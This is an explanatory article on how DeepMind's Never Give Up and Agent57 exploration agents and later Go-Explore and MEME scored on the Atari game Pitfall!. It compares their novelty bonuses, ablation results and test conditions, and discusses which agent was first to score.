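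## How did Never Give Up and Agent57 score, and which agent was first?

DeepMind's agents collected treasure from the screen image alone before the 2021 version of Go-Explore appeared. They were the usual kind of agent with a changed novelty bonus. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) reported an average of 8,400 points on Pitfall! in February 2020. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reported 18,756 a month later.

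### A bonus that starts afresh in every game

Never Give Up is built on R2D2, the DeepMind agent that had scored zero. It adds a bonus that depends mainly on how much the current situation differs from earlier ones in the same game. The agent stores each situation in a memory, which is empty when a game begins. At every step it finds the ten most similar situations in the memory and earns

1 / (√S + 0.001)

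where S is the sum of the ten similarities. An identical situation has a similarity of 1, and a very different one has a similarity close to 0. With the settings for Atari, a situation identical to all ten earns about 0.3, while one at an average distance from them earns about 30.

A slower, lifelong measure of novelty then multiplies this bonus by a factor between 1 and 5. It uses the prediction error from RND, in which one network learns to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. The error is largest on screens unlike those seen in training. As screens become familiar, the factor falls toward 1 rather than 0, so the bonus does not disappear.

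Never Give Up's memory is empty at the start of each game, so the first rooms earn a bonus again. This is the main difference from A3C's count-based bonus, which eventually ran out. The reset also reduces detachment, because the bonuses on the way to an unexplored area come back.

### Why an idle agent earns little

The most exploratory version of the agent adds 0.3 times the bonus to the game's reward. By the figures above, standing still earns about 0.1 per step, and moving to a situation of average novelty earns about 9, which outweighs several 1-point losses. In the A3C experiments, by contrast, a single loss canceled the bonus for ten new screens.

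An idle agent could still earn novelty rewards if the screen changed by itself, as when logs roll past in Pitfall! Never Give Up therefore compares learned summaries of the screen instead of the pixels. A network learns to make these summaries by predicting which action the agent took between two consecutive screens. Changes that the agent did not cause are of little use for this prediction, so the summaries can leave them out.

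Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested this idea in a maze whose walls changed color at random at every step. The game ended if the agent touched a wall, and the only reward was for novelty. With summaries from an untrained network, the agent learned to avoid the walls but not to explore. It could earn reward by moving back and forth between two squares, because the changing colors made every screen look new. An agent with only the RND bonus did not explore either. With trained summaries, the agent followed each path as far as it could before turning back.

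A poorly designed novelty bonus can therefore also produce a stand-still policy. The agent shuffles in place, as Pitfall Harry did near the start of the game, but this time because shuffling earns the bonus.

### One network, 32 policies

If the novelty bonus never disappears, the agent may keep seeking novelty and neglect the score. Never Give Up handles this by training one network to follow 32 policies, with the policy's number as an input. At one extreme, the policy maximizes only the game's reward, with a discount factor of 0.997. At the other, it gives the bonus its full weight of 0.3 and uses a discount factor of 0.99. The other 30 lie in between. Training runs 256 copies of the game in parallel, for a total of 35 billion frames, or more than 18 years of play.

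The published score comes from the purely reward-seeking policy. In one comparison, that policy averaged 7,800 points on Pitfall!, while the same network's most exploratory policy averaged 1,300. The agent visited 46 rooms per game on average and crossed 14 of them before its first treasure.

The reward-seeking policy benefits from the explorers mainly because they share a network. In the standard version, each policy trains only on games it played itself, but the reward-seeking policy can still use skills the network learned while exploring for novelty, such as jumping over logs. When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also trained the policies on each other's games, the average score on Pitfall! fell to 5,100, but results varied too much between runs to show that sharing games lowered the score.

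### Which part of Never Give Up mattered?

The table shows the agent's scores on Pitfall! after parts of it were changed or removed. Each score is an average over three training runs, given with the spread between runs.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Never Give Up, 32 policies | 8,400 ± 4,500 |
| 16 policies | 5,000 ± 1,200 |
| 8 policies | −1.9 ± 0.4 |
| 2 policies | −1.6 ± 0.9 |
| 1 policy, with the full bonus | 9,400 ± 2,200 |
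| 1 policy, without the lifelong factor | 15,200 ± 9,400 |
| 32 policies, without the lifelong factor | 7,700 ± 900 |
| 32 policies, without the game's reward | 600 ± 469 |
| R2D2 with only RND's lifelong bonus | −0.5 ± 0.3 |
| R2D2 without any bonus (modified update rule) | −3.5 ± 1.2 |

Scoring depended on the bonus that resets with each game. The agent scored without the lifelong factor, but agents with only a lifelong bonus, or no bonus, did not. The agent collected some treasure even when it got no reward for doing so, presumably because it ran into treasures while exploring.

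The 32 policies matter less in Pitfall! than the design suggests, since a single policy did at least as well. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues think this is because exploring and scoring call for very similar behavior in this game. But an agent that separates the two seems to need many intermediate policies. With only two or eight policies, the reward-seeking one scored slightly below zero. The more exploratory policies may still have found treasure in those runs, but the reward-seeking policy learned too little from them.

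The lifelong factor may even have done harm, for three possible reasons. Many rooms look alike, so the agent gets little extra reward for reaching a new one. The on-screen timer makes screens look new even when Harry has not moved. Agents trained with RND also tend to keep interacting with dangerous objects, which are common in Pitfall!

### What Agent57 changed

Never Give Up beat the average human on 51 of 57 Atari games, and Agent57 was the first agent to do so on all 57. It made four changes:

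- **Separate value networks.** One network estimates future game reward, and the other estimates future novelty. The agent adds the two estimates together, giving novelty the weight that the current policy calls for. Never Give Up had a single network for both, which could become unstable when the two kinds of reward differed greatly in size.
- **A bandit.** This is an algorithm that chooses among options by how well they have paid off so far. Before each game, it picks one of the 32 policies, based on recent scores. Never Give Up had divided its games evenly among the policies.
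- **Higher discount factors.** They now range from 0.99 to 0.9999. A reward 500 steps away keeps 0.7% of its value at 0.99, 22% at Never Give Up's maximum of 0.997, and 95% at 0.9999.
- **Longer training sequences.** The network learns from stretches of 160 steps instead of 80.

The bandit could in principle bring back the stand-still problem. It rates policies only by game score, so before the agent finds its first treasure, the bandit should favor the policies that lose the fewest points. But half of its choices during training are random, so it still selects the exploratory policies.

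Pitfall! was among the last six games on which Agent57 passed the human average. Agent57's score of 18,756 ± 9,784 is an average over six runs, taken at the point in training when that average was highest, which favors lucky peaks. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) lists Agent57's Pitfall! score as 13,655 ± 5,288.

### What the zero scores rule out

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also tested several versions of R2D2 and Never Give Up for the Agent57 paper. MuZero learns a model of the game and uses it to plan. Its score comes from its developers at DeepMind.

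| Agent | Novelty bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | No | 0.00 |
| R2D2, modified update rule | No | −0.45 ± 0.50 |
| The same, with a discount factor of 0.9999 | No | 0.00 |
| The same, with longer training sequences | No | 0.00 |
| The same, with a bandit choosing the discount factor | No | 0.00 |
| MuZero | No | 0.00 |
| Never Give Up | Yes | 15,334 ± 15,107 |
| Never Give Up with separate networks | Yes | 15,195 ± 8,005 |
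| Never Give Up with a bandit | Yes | 2,980 ± 2,919 |
| Agent57 with shorter training sequences | Yes | 16,403 ± 10,471 |
| Agent57 | Yes | 18,756 ± 9,784 |

The 0.9999 result is evidence that discounting did not cause the zeros, because a distant treasure keeps nearly all its value at that discount factor and the agent still scored 0. Reward clipping cannot explain the zeros either, because R2D2 compresses its value estimates instead of clipping rewards. The compression turns a value of 4,000 into about 66 and a value of −1 into about −0.4, so a treasure still counts about 160 times as much as a 1-point loss. The agents valued treasure highly enough but did not find any.

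Every agent in the table with a novelty bonus scored thousands of points, but the differences among them are harder to interpret. Never Give Up averaged almost twice its February score in this test, but the spread was nearly as large as the average. Separate networks did not raise the average. Adding only the bandit seems to have lowered it, perhaps because the bandit favored cautious policies, but three runs are too few to be sure. Agent57's changes made a clearer difference on other games, such as Skiing, where R2D2 beat the human average only with a very high discount factor.

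### Who was first?

Several agents had scored above zero before Never Give Up, but all had more help from people. DQfD, which Hester and colleagues presented in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, learned partly from recordings of human play and scored 57, the average an agent would get by collecting one money bag every 35 games. A successor, Ape-X DQfD, by Pohlen and colleagues, scored 3,997. The agent that Aytar and colleagues presented in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* learned from videos of people playing and scored 76,813.

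Other researchers, including Liu et al. and the developers of SOORL, used no demonstrations but gave their programs domain knowledge and tested them in a game without randomness.

| System | Published | Average score | Help | Randomness in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQfD | 2018 | 57 | Human demonstrations | No sticky actions |
| Ape-X DQfD | 2018 | 3,997 | Human demonstrations | No sticky actions |
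| Learning from YouTube | 2018 | 76,813 | Videos of human play | No sticky actions |
| SOORL | 2018 | −193.5 | Object positions, ready-made actions | None |
| Go-Explore, first results | 2018 | Over 21,000 | Room and position, saved game states | Random no-ops |
| Go-Explore, full paper | 2019 | 59,494 | Room and position, saved game states | No-ops and sticky actions |
| Never Give Up | February 2020 | 8,400 | None | Random no-ops |
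| Agent57 | March 2020 | 18,756 | None | Random no-ops |
| Go-Explore, adaptive images | 2021 | 6,954 | Saved game states | Sticky actions |
| Go-Explore, domain knowledge | 2021 | 102,571 | Room and position, saved game states | Sticky actions |
| Go-Explore, learned policy | 2021 | 20,093 | Room and position | Sticky actions |

Of these systems, DQfD was the first to average more than zero. Go-Explore was the first to do so without human demonstrations in a test that included any randomness. Never Give Up was the first to do so without demonstrations, domain knowledge or saved game states. In 2021, Go-Explore became the first to score with sticky actions and without demonstrations or domain knowledge, though it still used saved game states.

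The developers' claims fit this list once their conditions are included. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues call Never Give Up the first algorithm to earn rewards on Pitfall! without demonstrations, hand-crafted features or "manipulating the state of the environment". Ecoffet and colleagues wrote in 2021 that previous algorithms had been unable to score any points, but they counted only results with sticky actions. They also left out their own 2019 networks, which had scored with sticky actions.

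### The objections on each side

DeepMind's Agent57 paper criticizes Go-Explore as one of the methods that use hand-crafted features, domain knowledge or privileged training to "side-step the exploration problem". This criticism is fair for the 2019 version but applies less well to the 2021 version with adaptive images. Kapturowski and colleagues still consider the 2021 version's way of shrinking the screen "highly specific to Atari".

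Never Give Up's developers chose some of its settings by comparing results on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, so Pitfall! was not a fresh test of the finished agent. This tuning gave the agent no information about rooms or treasures, and on Pitfall! most of these settings made little difference.

Ecoffet and colleagues objected that DeepMind had tested its agents without sticky actions. They described Agent57's test conditions as easier, mostly deterministic, and below the standard the field had adopted. They had reason to worry because their first Go-Explore networks had lost most of their score under sticky actions.

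Agent57 could not have scored by replaying a memorized game, because it chose a random action 1% of the time in the tests. That is around 180 of the roughly 18,000 decisions in a full 20-minute game. Sticky actions are still much harsher, because they can interfere with a quarter of all decisions.

### What happened with sticky actions

MEME, a later DeepMind agent that Kapturowski and colleagues presented in 2022, provides better evidence on this dispute. It uses the same kind of novelty bonus as Agent57 but trained for 1 billion frames, compared with 90 billion for Agent57. To learn from less play, it trains all its policies on every game, reuses each piece of experience more often, and spreads new discoveries through its value estimates faster.

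| Agent | Frames | Without sticky actions | With sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | 1 billion | 274 ± 413 | |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 13,655 ± 5,288 | |
| MEME | 200 million | 574 ± 811 | 236 ± 494 |
| MEME | 1 billion | 46,735 ± 30,469 | 7,821 ± 16,816 |

Without sticky actions, MEME collected about 42% of the available treasure by value. With sticky actions during both training and testing, its average score was 83% lower, though still above the human average. The spread across its five runs was more than twice its average score, which suggests that one run scored close to 40,000 points and the other four hardly any.

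Ecoffet and colleagues were therefore right that test conditions matter a great deal on this game, but the result does not show that MEME had relied on a predictable game. Kapturowski and colleagues suggest that sticky actions damaged its novelty bonus instead. The network that summarizes the screen learns by predicting the agent's actions. Sticky actions sometimes replace the chosen action with the previous one, so the network trains on wrong answers. The researchers expect a much smaller gap if the actions used in training were recorded correctly, but they did not test this.

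MEME was the first of the agents compared here to average above zero with sticky actions and without demonstrations, domain knowledge or saved game states. Its average was slightly higher than the 6,954 Go-Explore scored with adaptive images.

### Zero scores and missing scores

An agent could score 0 on Pitfall! despite strong results on other games. MuZero beat the human average on 51 of the 57 games and had a higher median score than Agent57, but it scored exactly 0 on Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge. It also scored 0 on Tennis, the score an agent gets by avoiding play. Kapturowski and colleagues report that Muesli, another DeepMind agent, is also weak on hard-exploration games.

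A missing Pitfall! score does not mean that an agent scored zero. Many researchers use the Atari 100k benchmark, which gives an agent only 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. Kapturowski and colleagues note that this limit encourages researchers to focus on games where exploration is easier. An agent known only from that benchmark may have no Pitfall! score because nobody tested it on the game. The limit would also make a zero hard to interpret, since even MEME averaged only 574 points after 500 times as many frames.
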